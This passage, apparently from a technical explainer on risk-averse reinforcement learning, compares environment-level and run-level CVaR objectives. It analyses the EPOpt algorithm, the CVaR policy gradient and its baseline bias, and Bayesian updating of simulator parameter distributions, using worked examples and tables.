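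The budget applies to the whole run, which makes this adversary much weaker than the one in a rectangular robust Markov decision process. With ε = 0.1, the budgeted adversary can make one slip ten times as likely, or each of two slips in the same run about 3.2 times as likely. If it spreads the budget evenly over 100 steps, it can increase the probability of a slip by only 2.3% per step. An adversary that could use a factor of ten at every step could make a run with three slips a thousand times as likely.

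Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated vehicle crossing a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move added 1 to the cost, hitting an obstacle added 40 and ended the run, and 5% of moves went in a random direction. They computed one policy for the mean cost and another for CVaR at ε = 0.11, both on the original map. They then shifted obstacles at random to neighbouring cells and ran each policy 400 times. The mean policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy 5 times. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's cost was about 4% higher, at 18.9 against 18.1.

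The equivalence doesn't fully explain this result. A collision in a cell that was empty on the original map had zero probability on that map, so no reweighting of the original runs includes it. The CVaR policy presumably did well because the detours it made to allow for random moves also left room for misplaced obstacles.

Chow and colleagues claimed that, with a fine enough approximation, the algorithm that computed these policies would find the optimal policy for every ε at once. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refuted this with an example that has only one decision. Under CVaR, the agent must commit to a policy before the adversary chooses the reweighting. The algorithm instead lets the agent choose its actions in response to the reweighting, so its estimate can exceed what any policy achieves.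 Godbout and Durand then constructed a problem in which no single policy of the kind the algorithm produces is optimal for every starting ε. They recommend training a separate policy for each ε of interest. The equivalence between CVaR and the budgeted adversary still holds, because it concerns a fixed policy.

### Value at risk compared with CVaR

The theoretical case for CVaR over VaR rests largely on coherence, a set of conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet. For returns, they are:

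- If one return is at least as high as another in every outcome, its score is at least as high.
- Adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the score.
- Multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- The score of the sum of two returns is at least the sum of their scores.

CVaR meets all four conditions, but VaR fails the last. The last two conditions together imply that hedging by averaging two returns never gives a score below the average of their separate scores.

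Without this property, an objective can score a random mix of two policies below either policy alone. Suppose policy D is like A, except that it fails in a different environment. A robot that picks A or D by coin toss before each run has an expected return of 50 in two environments and 100 in the other eight. At ε = 0.15, A and D each have a CVaR of 33 and a VaR of 100, while the coin-tossing robot has 50 on both measures. Replacing a total failure in one environment with a partial failure in two therefore raises the CVaR but lowers the VaR.

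The dual form explains why CVaR avoids this. An adversary attacking a sum must use the same reweighting for both parts, so it can do no more damage than if it chose a reweighting for each part separately.

The lack of this property also makes VaR harder to optimise. Petrik gives an example with two stocks and three equally likely outcomes. The first stock returns 1, 1 and 0, and the second returns 0, −2 and 2. At ε = 0.4, the VaR of a portfolio rises to 0.67 when two thirds of the money is in the first stock, drops to 0.4 at four fifths, and climbs to 1 when all of it is. A method that improves the portfolio in small steps can get stuck on the lower peak. In the same example, CVaR has a single peak, when four fifths of the money is in the first stock.

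VaR doesn't measure how bad the tail is, so an optimiser can also improve the quantile by allowing larger disasters. In a case study by Sarykalin and colleagues, the portfolio with the best VaR had a maximum loss about 20% greater than that of the portfolio with the best CVaR. They remark that a trader may prefer VaR, because someone else pays for the extreme losses, while the company's owner will probably prefer CVaR.

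Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that if losses are normally distributed and the required average return is a binding constraint, then minimising VaR, CVaR or the variance selects the same portfolio. The choice between VaR and CVaR matters when returns are lopsided, as they are for a robot that usually walks well and occasionally falls.

CVaR also has drawbacks. Hau and colleagues showed that, in a known environment, the VaR of a run's return can be optimised by working backwards through the steps, provided the algorithm keeps track of the risk level. They also refuted the corresponding method for CVaR. CVaR can still be optimised by tracking the reward collected so far, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's form, but that quantity has no natural bounds and makes the problem larger.

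CVaR is also harder to learn from samples. A network can learn a mean by minimising squared error, and a similar error function exists for quantiles. Statisticians call such quantities elicitable. According to *Dual Representation of Expectile based Expected Shortfall and Its Properties* (2019), the only elicitable coherent measures are expectiles, a family that includes the mean but not CVaR with ε below 1. A network therefore can't learn CVaR alone by minimising such an error function, though one can estimate the quantile first and then average the shortfalls below it.

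CVaR averages over rare outcomes, which makes estimates of it noisy. Sarykalin and colleagues report simulations in which estimates of CVaR varied more than estimates of VaR at the same level, especially when extreme losses were relatively common. They consider this comparison unfair because CVaR and VaR at the same level describe different parts of the distribution. In one credit-risk example, CVaR at ε = 0.05 equalled VaR at ε = 0.01. But they advise against relying on CVaR without a good model of the tail. In robot training, this means having a source distribution with realistic extremes.

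## Does "worst" refer to environments or to single runs?

A worst-percentile objective can rank environments or single runs. Both versions are a form of conditional value at risk, and papers often call both simply CVaR, but they can favour different policies. Let R be the return of one run in an environment drawn from the source distribution, so that J(θ, p) is the mean of R when the environment's parameters are p. Then

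$$\text{environment CVaR} \;=\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon\big(J(\theta,p)\big), \qquad \text{run CVaR} \;=\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R)$$

Environment CVaR averages returns over the runs in each environment, which averages out luck, and then selects the worst fraction ε of environments. Run CVaR pools the runs from all environments and selects the worst fraction ε of runs. A run can fall into that fraction because its environment is hard or because the agent was unlucky.

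### A coin-flip example

Suppose there are two equally likely environments. In environment 1, each run returns 0 or 100 with equal probability, so the mean return is 50. In environment 2, every run returns 40.

At ε = 0.5, environment CVaR is 40, the mean return in environment 2. A quarter of all runs return 0, half return 40 and a quarter return 100. The worst half consists of all the runs that return 0 and half of those that return 40, so run CVaR is their mean, 20.

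| ε | Environment CVaR | Run CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 43.3 | 26.7 |
| 1 | 45 | 45 |

Every run that returns 0 comes from environment 1, which is the better environment on average. An algorithm that trains on the worst half of runs therefore takes half its data from environment 1, and only from runs in which the coin came up wrong. If the policy can't influence the coin, it can't learn anything useful from those runs.

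The two versions can also rank policies differently. A second policy that returns 30 on every run in both environments scores 30 on both measures. The first policy scores higher than that on environment CVaR (40) but lower on run CVaR (20).

### What EPOpt ranks

Rajeswaran and colleagues define their objective in terms of each environment's expected return, which makes it environment CVaR. But in each iteration, their algorithm draws 240 environments, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy using the runs with returns at or below the ε-percentile. A single run isn't enough to determine an environment's expected return, so the algorithm ranks runs rather than environments.

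The same mismatch appears in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*. Greenberg and colleagues state an objective over environments, and their basic algorithm can run several trials in each. It ranks environments by their average return and trains on every trial from the lowest-ranked ones, including trials that went well. But in the experiments they used only one trial per environment. Each trial contained more than one episode (two in the robot tasks), so the ranking still involved a little averaging.

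For the hopper, the mismatch probably mattered little by the end of training. Rajeswaran and colleagues measured how much returns varied within each environment from different starting conditions. For the policy trained at ε = 0.1, the 10th percentile return was almost the same as the mean. Luck probably had a larger effect earlier in training, when the policy was still learning to stay upright and was adding random noise to its actions.

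### How far apart the two scores can be

Run CVaR is never higher than environment CVaR, as the dual form shows. Environment CVaR is the lowest expected return an adversary can reach by multiplying the probability of each environment by up to 1/ε, which changes the probability of every run in that environment by the same factor. An adversary that reweights runs can do the same, but it can also put more weight on the low-return runs within an environment, so the minimum it reaches is no higher.

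In the coin-flip example, the adversary that reweights environments doubles the probability of environment 2 and removes environment 1, which gives a mean return of 40. The adversary that reweights runs doubles the probability of the runs that return 0, removes those that return 100, and keeps the probability of environment 2 unchanged, which gives a mean return of 20.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's form also limits the size of the gap:

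$$0 \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(J) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\,|R-J|$$

Here E|R − J| is the average distance between a run's return and the mean return of its environment. The limit follows from setting y to the quantile of J. A run's shortfall below y is at most its environment's shortfall plus the amount by which the run falls below its environment's mean. The second amount averages half of E|R − J|, because deviations above and below a mean balance out. In the coin-flip example, the limit is 25 and the actual gap is 20.

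The scores are therefore nearly equal when returns vary little within each environment, but how little they must vary depends on ε. At ε = 0.1, an average deviation of 50 could lower the score by as much as 250.

A policy's environment CVaR is always at least as high as its run CVaR, so EPOpt trains on a cautious substitute for its stated objective. But the best policy for the substitute may not be the best for the objective, as the policy that always returns 30 shows.

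Averaging several runs per environment before ranking narrows the gap. In the coin-flip example at ε = 0.5, the score rises from 20 with one run per environment to 30 with two, 33.8 with four and 37.6 with ten. However, more runs per environment means fewer environments for the same budget. With 240 runs, ten per environment leaves 24 environments, and the worst 10% is only two or three. The same ranking noise affects evaluation.

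### Which randomness belongs to the environment

The distinction depends on what the designer includes in p. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a maze whose shortest route crosses a zone that is guarded in 20% of runs. Meeting the guard brings a random penalty, 32 on average. The expected penalty per crossing is only 6.4, so the shortest route has the highest mean return. But in the worst 5% of crossings the penalty averages about 76, so a longer route that avoids the zone has the better run CVaR.

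If the designer treats the guard's presence as chance within a single maze, there is only one environment. Environment CVaR then equals the ordinary mean at every ε, and the shortest route is best. If p instead specifies whether the guard is present and how large the payment is, each combination is a separate environment, and the longer route also has the best environment CVaR.

Moving more of the simulator's randomness into p can only lower environment CVaR, bringing it closer to run CVaR. If p fixes all that randomness and the policy is deterministic, each environment has only one possible return, so the two scores are equal.

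### Policies for the worst runs

When the goal is to maximize the mean return in a known environment, the best action depends only on the current state. For run CVaR, it can also depend on the reward collected so far.

Suppose a run has two rounds. The first gives a reward of 0 or 60 with equal probability. In the second, the agent chooses between a guaranteed 40 and a gamble that gives 0 or 100 with equal probability. At ε = 0.5, the four possible plans score as follows.

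| After a first reward of 0 | After a first reward of 60 | Run CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 40 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 30 |
| Safe | Gamble | 40 |
| Gamble | Safe | 50 |

The best plan is to gamble only after a first reward of 0. An agent that can't remember its first reward has to treat both cases alike, and scores at most 40.

The threshold y in Rockafellar and Uryasev's form explains this plan. For the best plan, y is 100. After a first reward of 60, the agent needs another 40, which the safe option provides exactly. After a first reward of 0, the safe option leaves a shortfall of 60, while the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 50.

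Lim and Malik point out in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that an agent can take more risks once it has collected a large reward. This is true once the total is safely past the threshold. But an agent far below the threshold can also benefit from taking risks, because each extra unit of reward reduces the shortfall by one unit. Caution helps most when the threshold is within reach.

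Simple dynamic programming fails here because the best action depends on past rewards. It works backwards and chooses an action for each state without regard to how the agent got there. If it compares the second-round options by their own CVaR, the gamble scores 0 and the safe option scores 40, so it always chooses the safe option and ends up with 40 instead of 50.

Lim and Malik show that this approach can fail even when the best policy needs no memory. In a numerical version of their example, each of two rounds pays 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and the agent can take a certain 5 instead of the second gamble. At ε = 0.2, the worst fifth of second-round gambles all pay 0, so the step-by-step method takes the 5, and the run CVaR is 5. But an agent that takes the second gamble ends with a total of 0 in only 9% of runs, and its run CVaR is 55.

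Some researchers instead use dynamic CVaR, which applies CVaR afresh at every step, rather than static CVaR, which is the CVaR of the total return. Dynamic CVaR permits ordinary dynamic programming, but Lim and Malik find it hard to interpret and show that it can be too pessimistic or too optimistic about the total return. They also examined a common shortcut in distributional reinforcement learning, where the agent learns the whole distribution of future returns and picks the action with the best CVaR at each step. This shortcut generally doesn't find the best policy for either objective.

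A correct method adds the missing information to the state. Bäuerle and Ott showed in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* that, with this larger state, optimising static CVaR reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. In the version that Lim and Malik describe, the added information is the return still needed to reach the threshold y. It starts at y, and each reward r changes it from s to (s − r)/γ. The procedure finds the best policy for a fixed y, resets y to the ε-quantile of that policy's returns, and repeats.

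The procedure can stop at the wrong answer if the starting value of y is poor. In the two-round example with y = 40, the best response to a first reward of 0 is to play safe. The quantile of the resulting returns is again 40, so the procedure stops with a score of 40. Trying several starting values reduces this risk.

Lim and Malik add that learning can be slow, because the agent may have to experience the same transition under many thresholds. Luo and Delage write that practitioners often settle for policies that use only the current state, which are simpler and have performed well in experiments.

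### Policies for the worst environments

Environment CVaR averages returns within each environment, so a lucky or unlucky start is not in itself a reason to change behaviour. Memory still helps because past observations can reveal which environment the agent is in. For example, a robot whose first hop falls short might infer that its torso is heavy.

Bäuerle and Rieder worked out the theory of this case in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019). They treat uncertainty about the model separately from randomness within a known model, as people seem to do. In a well-known experiment, most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix of the two.

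Under some technical conditions, an optimal policy for environment CVaR also has the highest mean return under a more pessimistic source distribution, which raises the probability of any environment by a factor of at most 1/ε. The proof relies on the policy not affecting how likely each environment is. The policy does affect how likely each run is, which also makes gradient estimates for run CVaR easier to bias.

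Once the pessimistic distribution is known, ordinary dynamic programming works if the state includes the agent's belief. The belief is the probability the agent assigns to each environment, updated by Bayes' rule after every observation.

Bäuerle and Rieder give the example of a statistician who must decide whether an experiment succeeds with probability 1/3 or 2/3. Each observation costs 1, and a wrong decision costs 10. Suppose the statistician initially assigns a 10% probability to the value 1/3. One plan is to choose 2/3 at once. Another is to observe one trial, then choose 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. This second plan is wrong a third of the time in either environment. The table shows the costs at ε = 0.2.

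| Plan | Mean cost | Worst 20% of environments | Worst 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Observe once, then decide | 4.3 | 4.3 | 11 |

Deciding at once has a lower average cost but is always wrong in the rarer environment. Observing has an average cost of 4.3 in each environment, so it is better for environment CVaR when ε is below about 0.23. Deciding at once is better for run CVaR, because a misleading observation leads to a total cost of 11 in a third of runs.

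An agent needs memory to benefit from such information. The policies in *Train Hard, Fight Easy* receive the history of states, actions and rewards, so they can adapt to the environment they are in. EPOpt's policies receive only the current state, so they can't adapt in this way.

### Choosing between the two

Environment CVaR suits a system that will run many times under the same conditions. For instance, a cooling system runs many times in one building, so luck largely averages out, but the difficulty of cooling that building remains.

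Run CVaR is the better choice when one bad run does irreversible harm. Godbout and Durand mention planning a surgical path to an organ, where a short path may pass too close to an artery. A good mean return over repeated operations does not help a patient who is injured in one of them.

Environment CVaR can miss a danger that is equally common in every environment. If a policy returns 0 in 2% of runs and 100 in the rest, regardless of environment, the mean return is always 98, so environment CVaR is 98 at every ε. Run CVaR is 80 at ε = 0.1 and 0 at ε = 0.02.

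An engineer who wants protection against hard environments but ranks them by single runs should check how much returns vary between runs in the same environment. If they vary a lot, using some of the available runs to repeat environments will give a more reliable ranking.

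## How does the EPOpt algorithm train on the worst fraction?

EPOpt, short for Ensemble Policy Optimization, trains on the worst fraction by passing only the lowest-scoring simulated runs to an ordinary training algorithm. Rajeswaran and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. A second part of the method uses data from the target environment to correct the source distribution.

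### One iteration

Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of environment parameters from the source distribution.
2. Run the current policy once in each environment, for up to 1,000 time steps.
3. Compute the return of each run and find the ε-quantile of the 240 returns.
4. Keep the runs with returns at or below that quantile. At ε = 0.1, this leaves 24 runs.
5. Update the policy once, using only the runs that remain.

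The last step can use any policy gradient method that learns from batches of runs. Such a method estimates how a small change in the policy's weights would affect the expected return, and then moves the weights in the direction that raises it. The basic formula is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The sum points in the direction that makes the run's actions more likely. The factor R − b determines how strongly to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the factor is negative. The number b is the baseline. In ordinary training, every constant baseline gives the same expected gradient, and a well-chosen one, such as the average return, makes the estimate less noisy.

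Rajeswaran and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy's action probabilities. Their policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which computed an average torque for each joint. Random noise added to that average let the robot explore, and training also adjusted the amount of noise. At ε = 1, TRPO did much better than REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient method.

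### The warm start

Learning was unstable when Rajeswaran and colleagues used a small ε from the start. When training for 200 iterations, they therefore used all 240 runs (ε = 1) for the first 100 iterations and switched to the intended ε for the last 100.

Their explanation is that a policy gradient makes good runs more likely and poor runs less likely, so an agent trained on only poor runs mostly learns what to avoid. This can restrict the exploration needed to find good runs. An untrained hopper, for instance, falls over almost immediately in nearly every run. The worst 24 runs are the quickest falls, and any run in which the robot hops forward is among the 216 that EPOpt discards. Later researchers replaced the sudden switch with a gradual reduction in ε.

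### The gradient of CVaR

EPOpt's update looks like an ordinary policy gradient on a smaller set of runs. The baseline determines whether the update raises the worst-percentile objective. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) derived the correct gradient for the CVaR of run returns in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*.

Let f_θ(z) be the probability density of the return z under the policy with weights θ, and let q be the ε-quantile. By definition, the tail has probability ε, and CVaR is the mean return within it:

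$$\int_{-\infty}^{q} f_\theta(z)\,dz = \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{-\infty}^{q} z\, f_\theta(z)\,dz$$

A change in θ has two effects on CVaR. It changes the probabilities of the returns within the tail, and it moves the boundary q. Differentiating the second equation therefore gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\int_{-\infty}^{q} z\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(z)\,dz \;+\; q\, f_\theta(q)\, \nabla_\theta q\right]$$

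The second term is awkward, because it contains the density at the quantile and the rate at which the quantile moves, and both are hard to estimate from samples. But the tail's probability is always ε, so the derivative of the first equation is zero:

$$0 = \int_{-\infty}^{q} \nabla_\theta f_\theta(z)\,dz \;+\; f_\theta(q)\,\nabla_\theta q$$

This equation expresses the awkward quantity as an integral over the tail. Substituting it gives

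$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{-\infty}^{q} (z-q)\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(z)\,dz \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[(R-q)\,\nabla_\theta \log f_\theta(R) \,\big|\, R \le q\big]$$

The last step rewrites the gradient of f as f times the gradient of log f, which turns the integral into an average over runs in the tail.

In practice, nobody knows the density of the return. The probability of a whole run is easier to work with, because it is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and only the former depend on θ. Tamar and colleagues proved that the same result holds with whole runs in place of returns. For N sampled runs, the estimate is

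$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q} (R_i-\hat q)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

where q̂ is the quantile of the sample. This is an ordinary policy gradient on the worst runs, with the quantile as the baseline. The proof assumes that returns are bounded and have no ties. The sample quantile isn't exactly the true one, so the estimate has a small bias, which shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

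Luo and Delage note that Rockafellar and Uryasev's form of CVaR gives a similar gradient. With the threshold y fixed at the quantile q, each run receives a single reward at its end, which is 0 if the run's return R is above q and R − q if it is below. This reward is the weight in the formula above.

Tamar and colleagues tested their method on Tetris with ε = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update. They changed the scoring so that clearing four lines at once earned 16 points and clearing one line earned 1. Like Rajeswaran and colleagues, they began with a policy that ordinary training had already improved. Their method raised the CVaR but lowered the average score. The resulting policy was less likely to build deep wells, which can lead to large clears but raise the height of the board.

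### Why the baseline has to be the quantile

Suppose an algorithm keeps the worst runs but subtracts some other number b. Its expected gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R) \;+\; (q-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(R \le c)\,\Big|_{c=q}$$

The second term, the bias, contains the rate at which the probability of scoring below a fixed cut-off c changes with θ. When ε = 1, every run counts, so this probability is always 1 and the term disappears. When ε is smaller, changing the policy can move runs into or out of the tail, so the term disappears only if b = q or the probability does not change with θ. If b is below q, the bias pushes the policy towards scoring below the cut-off more often.

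Suppose an algorithm samples 40 runs at ε = 0.1 and keeps the four worst, with returns of 800, 1,500, 1,900 and 2,000. The sample quantile is 2,000, and the mean of the four is 1,550.

| Return | Weight with the quantile as baseline | Weight with no baseline | Weight with the mean of the kept runs as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | −1,200 | 800 | −750 |
| 1,500 | −500 | 1,500 | −50 |
| 1,900 | −100 | 1,900 | 350 |
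| 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 450 |

With the quantile as the baseline, none of the four runs has a positive weight, so the update makes bad runs less likely, and the worst run has the most influence. Without a baseline, all four weights are positive, so the update reinforces the behaviour that put these runs in the tail. With the mean as the baseline, the update reinforces the better two runs, although 36 discarded runs did at least as well.

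Tamar and colleagues give an example in which the gradient can point the wrong way. The return has a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and ε = 0.5. Raising θ by 1 raises CVaR by 1, so the true gradient is 1. Without a baseline, the expected gradient is

$$1-\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\theta \;\approx\; 1-0.8\,\theta$$

which is negative when θ is above about 1.25. At θ = 5 it is about −3, so training would make the policy worse. (The paper's appendix has a plus sign here, but its gradient formula gives a minus.)

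An algorithm that keeps all N runs can still use a baseline to reduce noise. In the version based on Rockafellar and Uryasev's form, every run has a final reward, which is 0 for runs above the quantile. Subtracting the same constant from all these rewards doesn't change the expected gradient. EPOpt can't do this because it discards the runs above the quantile.

### Why CVaR over environments is different

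EPOpt's stated objective is environment CVaR. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg and colleagues proved that its gradient is unbiased with any baseline that doesn't depend on θ. In the notation used here, their theorem is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon\big(J(\theta,p)\big) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta,p)\,\big|\, J(\theta,p)\le q_\varepsilon(\theta)\,\big]$$

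The right-hand side is the average of the ordinary policy gradients in the tail environments.

The proof again begins with the fixed probability of the tail. Changing the policy may move some environments into the tail and others out, but it doesn't change how likely each environment is (a better gait doesn't make slippery floors rarer). The environments that enter must therefore have the same total probability as those that leave. Both groups are at the boundary, where the expected return equals the quantile, so the exchange has no first-order effect on the mean of the tail. Only the policy's effect on returns within the tail environments remains.

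Within each of these hard environments, training uses every run, so the policy can learn from successes as well as failures. The probabilities of these runs always add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from all their returns doesn't change the average policy update, just as in ordinary training. Run CVaR lacks this property because the policy directly affects the probability of each run.

The theorem assumes that the environments in the tail are known. An algorithm that ranks environments by sampled returns has to estimate which ones they are. EPOpt samples only one run per environment, so its estimate depends on the same actions used in the update. A run with unlucky actions is more likely to stay in the batch, which brings back the bias.

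One might expect this bias to be negligible when luck has little effect on returns. A small calculation shows otherwise. Suppose the policy picks a number with mean θ and standard deviation 0.1, and the return is that number plus an environment effect with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, both normally distributed. Luck then accounts for only 1% of the variance in returns. At θ = 5 and ε = 0.5, without a baseline, the expected gradient depends on how many runs the algorithm averages before ranking the environments:

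| Runs per environment | Expected gradient (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2.97 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

With one run per environment, the result is almost as bad as in Tamar and colleagues' example. The bias comes from environments near the cut-off, where a slightly better or worse action decides whether the run stays in the batch. Making the actions less random leaves fewer such environments, but it also makes each run's log-probability gradient larger, and the two effects cancel. Averaging more runs per environment reduces the bias because each run then has less influence on whether its environment is selected. The gradients of run CVaR and environment CVaR therefore need different baselines, even though the two values are close for a trained hopper.

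### EPOpt's learned baseline

EPOpt's baseline is a linear function that predicts future return from features that vary over the course of a run. It is neither the quantile nor a constant. Rajeswaran and colleagues fitted the function only to the runs that EPOpt keeps, and reported that this worked well in practice. They cite Tamar and colleagues for the point that the gradient is biased without a baseline. That is true, but the derivation requires the quantile as the baseline, and a prediction fitted to the worst runs will usually be below it.

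The resulting bias is probably moderate, since it is proportional to the distance between the baseline and the quantile. In Tamar and colleagues' example, using the mean of the tail as the baseline gives an expected gradient of 0.36 at ε = 0.5 and 0.17 at ε = 0.1. Both are too small but have the right sign. If the gradient is only too short, this matters little with TRPO, which sets the length of each step separately. But in a network with thousands of weights, the bias may also change the direction of the step.

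Rajeswaran and colleagues tested what happens without the baseline. With ε = 1 throughout, the hopper learned poorly. In a second test, they trained for 100 iterations at ε = 1 with the baseline, then for 100 at ε = 0.1 with or without it. Without the baseline, the average return dropped very quickly after the switch. They concluded that the results supported Tamar and colleagues' theory.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop was due to bias. A missing baseline also makes the gradient noisier, and noise alone was enough to spoil training at ε = 1, where a missing baseline causes no bias. A comparison with the quantile as the baseline would have helped separate the two effects.

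In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and colleagues describe methods like EPOpt as accepting extra bias in return for less noise. As a result, Tamar and colleagues' proof of convergence to a local optimum no longer applies. Recent experiments suggest that this trade-off can be worthwhile. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) compared the unbiased CVaR gradient with CVaR-PPO, which closely resembles EPOpt because it trains both the policy and a learned baseline on only the worst runs. CVaR-PPO uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a successor to TRPO.

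In a task where a car crosses a road network with random delays, CVaR-PPO, the biased method, learned much faster than the unbiased method at ε = 0.05, although two of its eight training attempts never learned to reach the goal. In a maze with a guarded shortcut, the unbiased method failed to reach the goal in all six attempts, while CVaR-PPO found the route with the best CVaR in two, took the risky shortcut in one and failed in three. Mead and colleagues attribute the unbiased method's weakness partly to its lack of a learned baseline. They also point out that it weights every action by the return of the whole run, including rewards from before the action, which makes it harder to tell which actions mattered.

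### Robustness in simulation

Rajeswaran and colleagues evaluated EPOpt on the hopper and on the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged robot that has to run forward using six joint torques. They varied four physical parameters for each robot, drawing each from a normal distribution cut off at fixed limits. The table gives each parameter's mean, standard deviation, and limits.

| Parameter | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
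|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 6.0 ± 1.5 (3.0 to 9.0) | 6.0 ± 1.5 (3.0 to 9.0) |
| Ground friction | 2.0 ± 0.25 (1.5 to 2.5) | 0.5 ± 0.1 (0.3 to 0.7) |
| Joint damping | 2.5 ± 1.0 (1.0 to 4.0) | 1.5 ± 0.5 (0.5 to 2.5) |
| Joint inertia | 1.0 ± 0.25 (0.5 to 1.5) | 0.125 ± 0.04 (0.05 to 0.2) |

The first experiment varied only the hopper's torso mass. EPOpt trained a policy at ε = 0.1 on masses drawn from the distribution in the table. Unlike the single-mass policies described earlier, this policy succeeded at almost every mass tested. It also lost almost no return at any particular mass, so in this case robustness did not require a noticeably more cautious gait.

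This comparison changes two things at once, because EPOpt both trains on many masses and concentrates on the worst runs. The second experiment separates these effects. With all four parameters varying, Rajeswaran and colleagues compared a policy trained only at the mean parameters with EPOpt policies trained at ε = 1 and ε = 0.1. They tested each policy over a grid of torso masses and frictions, the two parameters with the largest effect. The ε = 0.1 policy performed well over the widest range and clearly had the highest 10th-percentile return. Results for the half-cheetah were similar. In tests of other values, lowering ε generally made returns vary less but slightly reduced their average.

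The third experiment tested torso masses that the source distribution left out. Every training environment had a torso mass of 6, while friction, damping and inertia varied as before. The resulting policy still worked over a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than when training included different masses. CVaR's guarantee doesn't cover this result, since masses other than 6 had zero probability in training. The policy probably worked because a gait that can cope with unexpected friction and damping has some margin left for an unexpected mass. That margin could be smaller for other kinds of error, and all the target environments were simulated, so the experiments don't show how well the policies would transfer to a physical robot.

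### Updating the source distribution

These experiments used a source distribution broad enough to include the target or come close to it. An engineer may not know enough to choose such a distribution, and a robot's properties can also change with wear. The second part of the method therefore repeatedly trains a robust policy on the current source distribution, runs the policy in the target environment, and uses the data from that run to update the distribution.

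The update follows Bayes' rule. If P(p) is the current probability of the parameters p, then after a run with states s_t and actions a_t the new probability is

$$P(p \mid \text{run}) \;\propto\; P(p)\,\prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, p)$$

The product measures how well a simulator with parameters p predicts what happened at each step. A single run can be very informative because it contains many steps. If each observed step is only 1% more likely with a torso mass of 9 than with a mass of 6, a run of 1,000 steps is about 21,000 times more likely with a mass of 9.

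Computing the new distribution exactly is impractical, so Rajeswaran and colleagues sampled many candidate values of p and weighted each one by how well it explained the run. They also corrected the weights for how often the sampling procedure picks each value. They then fitted a normal distribution to the weighted candidates and used it as the source distribution for the next round.

A test of this adaptation set the hopper's true mass and friction far from the values that were likely under the initial source distribution. After 10 rounds, the distribution closely matched the target. Five runs in the target environment were enough for a policy with a return above 2,500, and 11 were enough for a good policy. TRPO trained in the target environment from random weights would need more than 20,000 runs to reach the same level.

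The comparison counts only runs in the target environment, but the method also needs a simulator and many simulated runs. The four-parameter experiment used 200 iterations of 240 runs, or 48,000 in total. This tradeoff is worthwhile when real runs are slow or may damage the robot. The target in this test was the same simulator with a different setting, so some value of p described it exactly. On a physical robot, the best-fitting p may partly compensate for effects that the simulator leaves out, and the product over many steps can make the update overconfident in that value.

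Rajeswaran and colleagues acknowledge that sampling takes a lot of computation as the number of parameters grows. If the initial distribution gives the true parameters very low probability, the candidates must be drawn from a different distribution that covers the whole range, so they sampled mass and friction uniformly in this test.

Updating also changes how much protection a given ε provides. As the source distribution narrows, its worst 10% becomes less extreme, and the policy can safely be less cautious. If the distribution shrinks to a single value of p, the choice of ε no longer matters. An update that narrows the distribution around the wrong value therefore removes protection that is still necessary.

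## How does the choice of epsilon change robustness and average performance?

Lowering ε usually reduces average return but improves returns in the hardest environments. Theory predicts the direction of this tradeoff but not its size. In experiments, the loss in average return has ranged from about 5% to nearly half, though in some tasks a small ε improved both average return and returns in the hardest environments, or worsened both.

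### What is certain

Godbout and Durand note that a fixed policy's CVaR never falls as ε rises. A score of 60 at ε = 0.5 is therefore no evidence that a policy is better than one that scores 50 at ε = 0.1. A fair comparison uses the same ε for both.

Let θ₁ be the policy with the highest mean and θ_ε the policy with the highest CVaR at ε, and write J₁ for the mean. Then

$$J_1(\theta_\varepsilon) \le J_1(\theta_1), \qquad J_\varepsilon(\theta_1) \le J_\varepsilon(\theta_\varepsilon)$$

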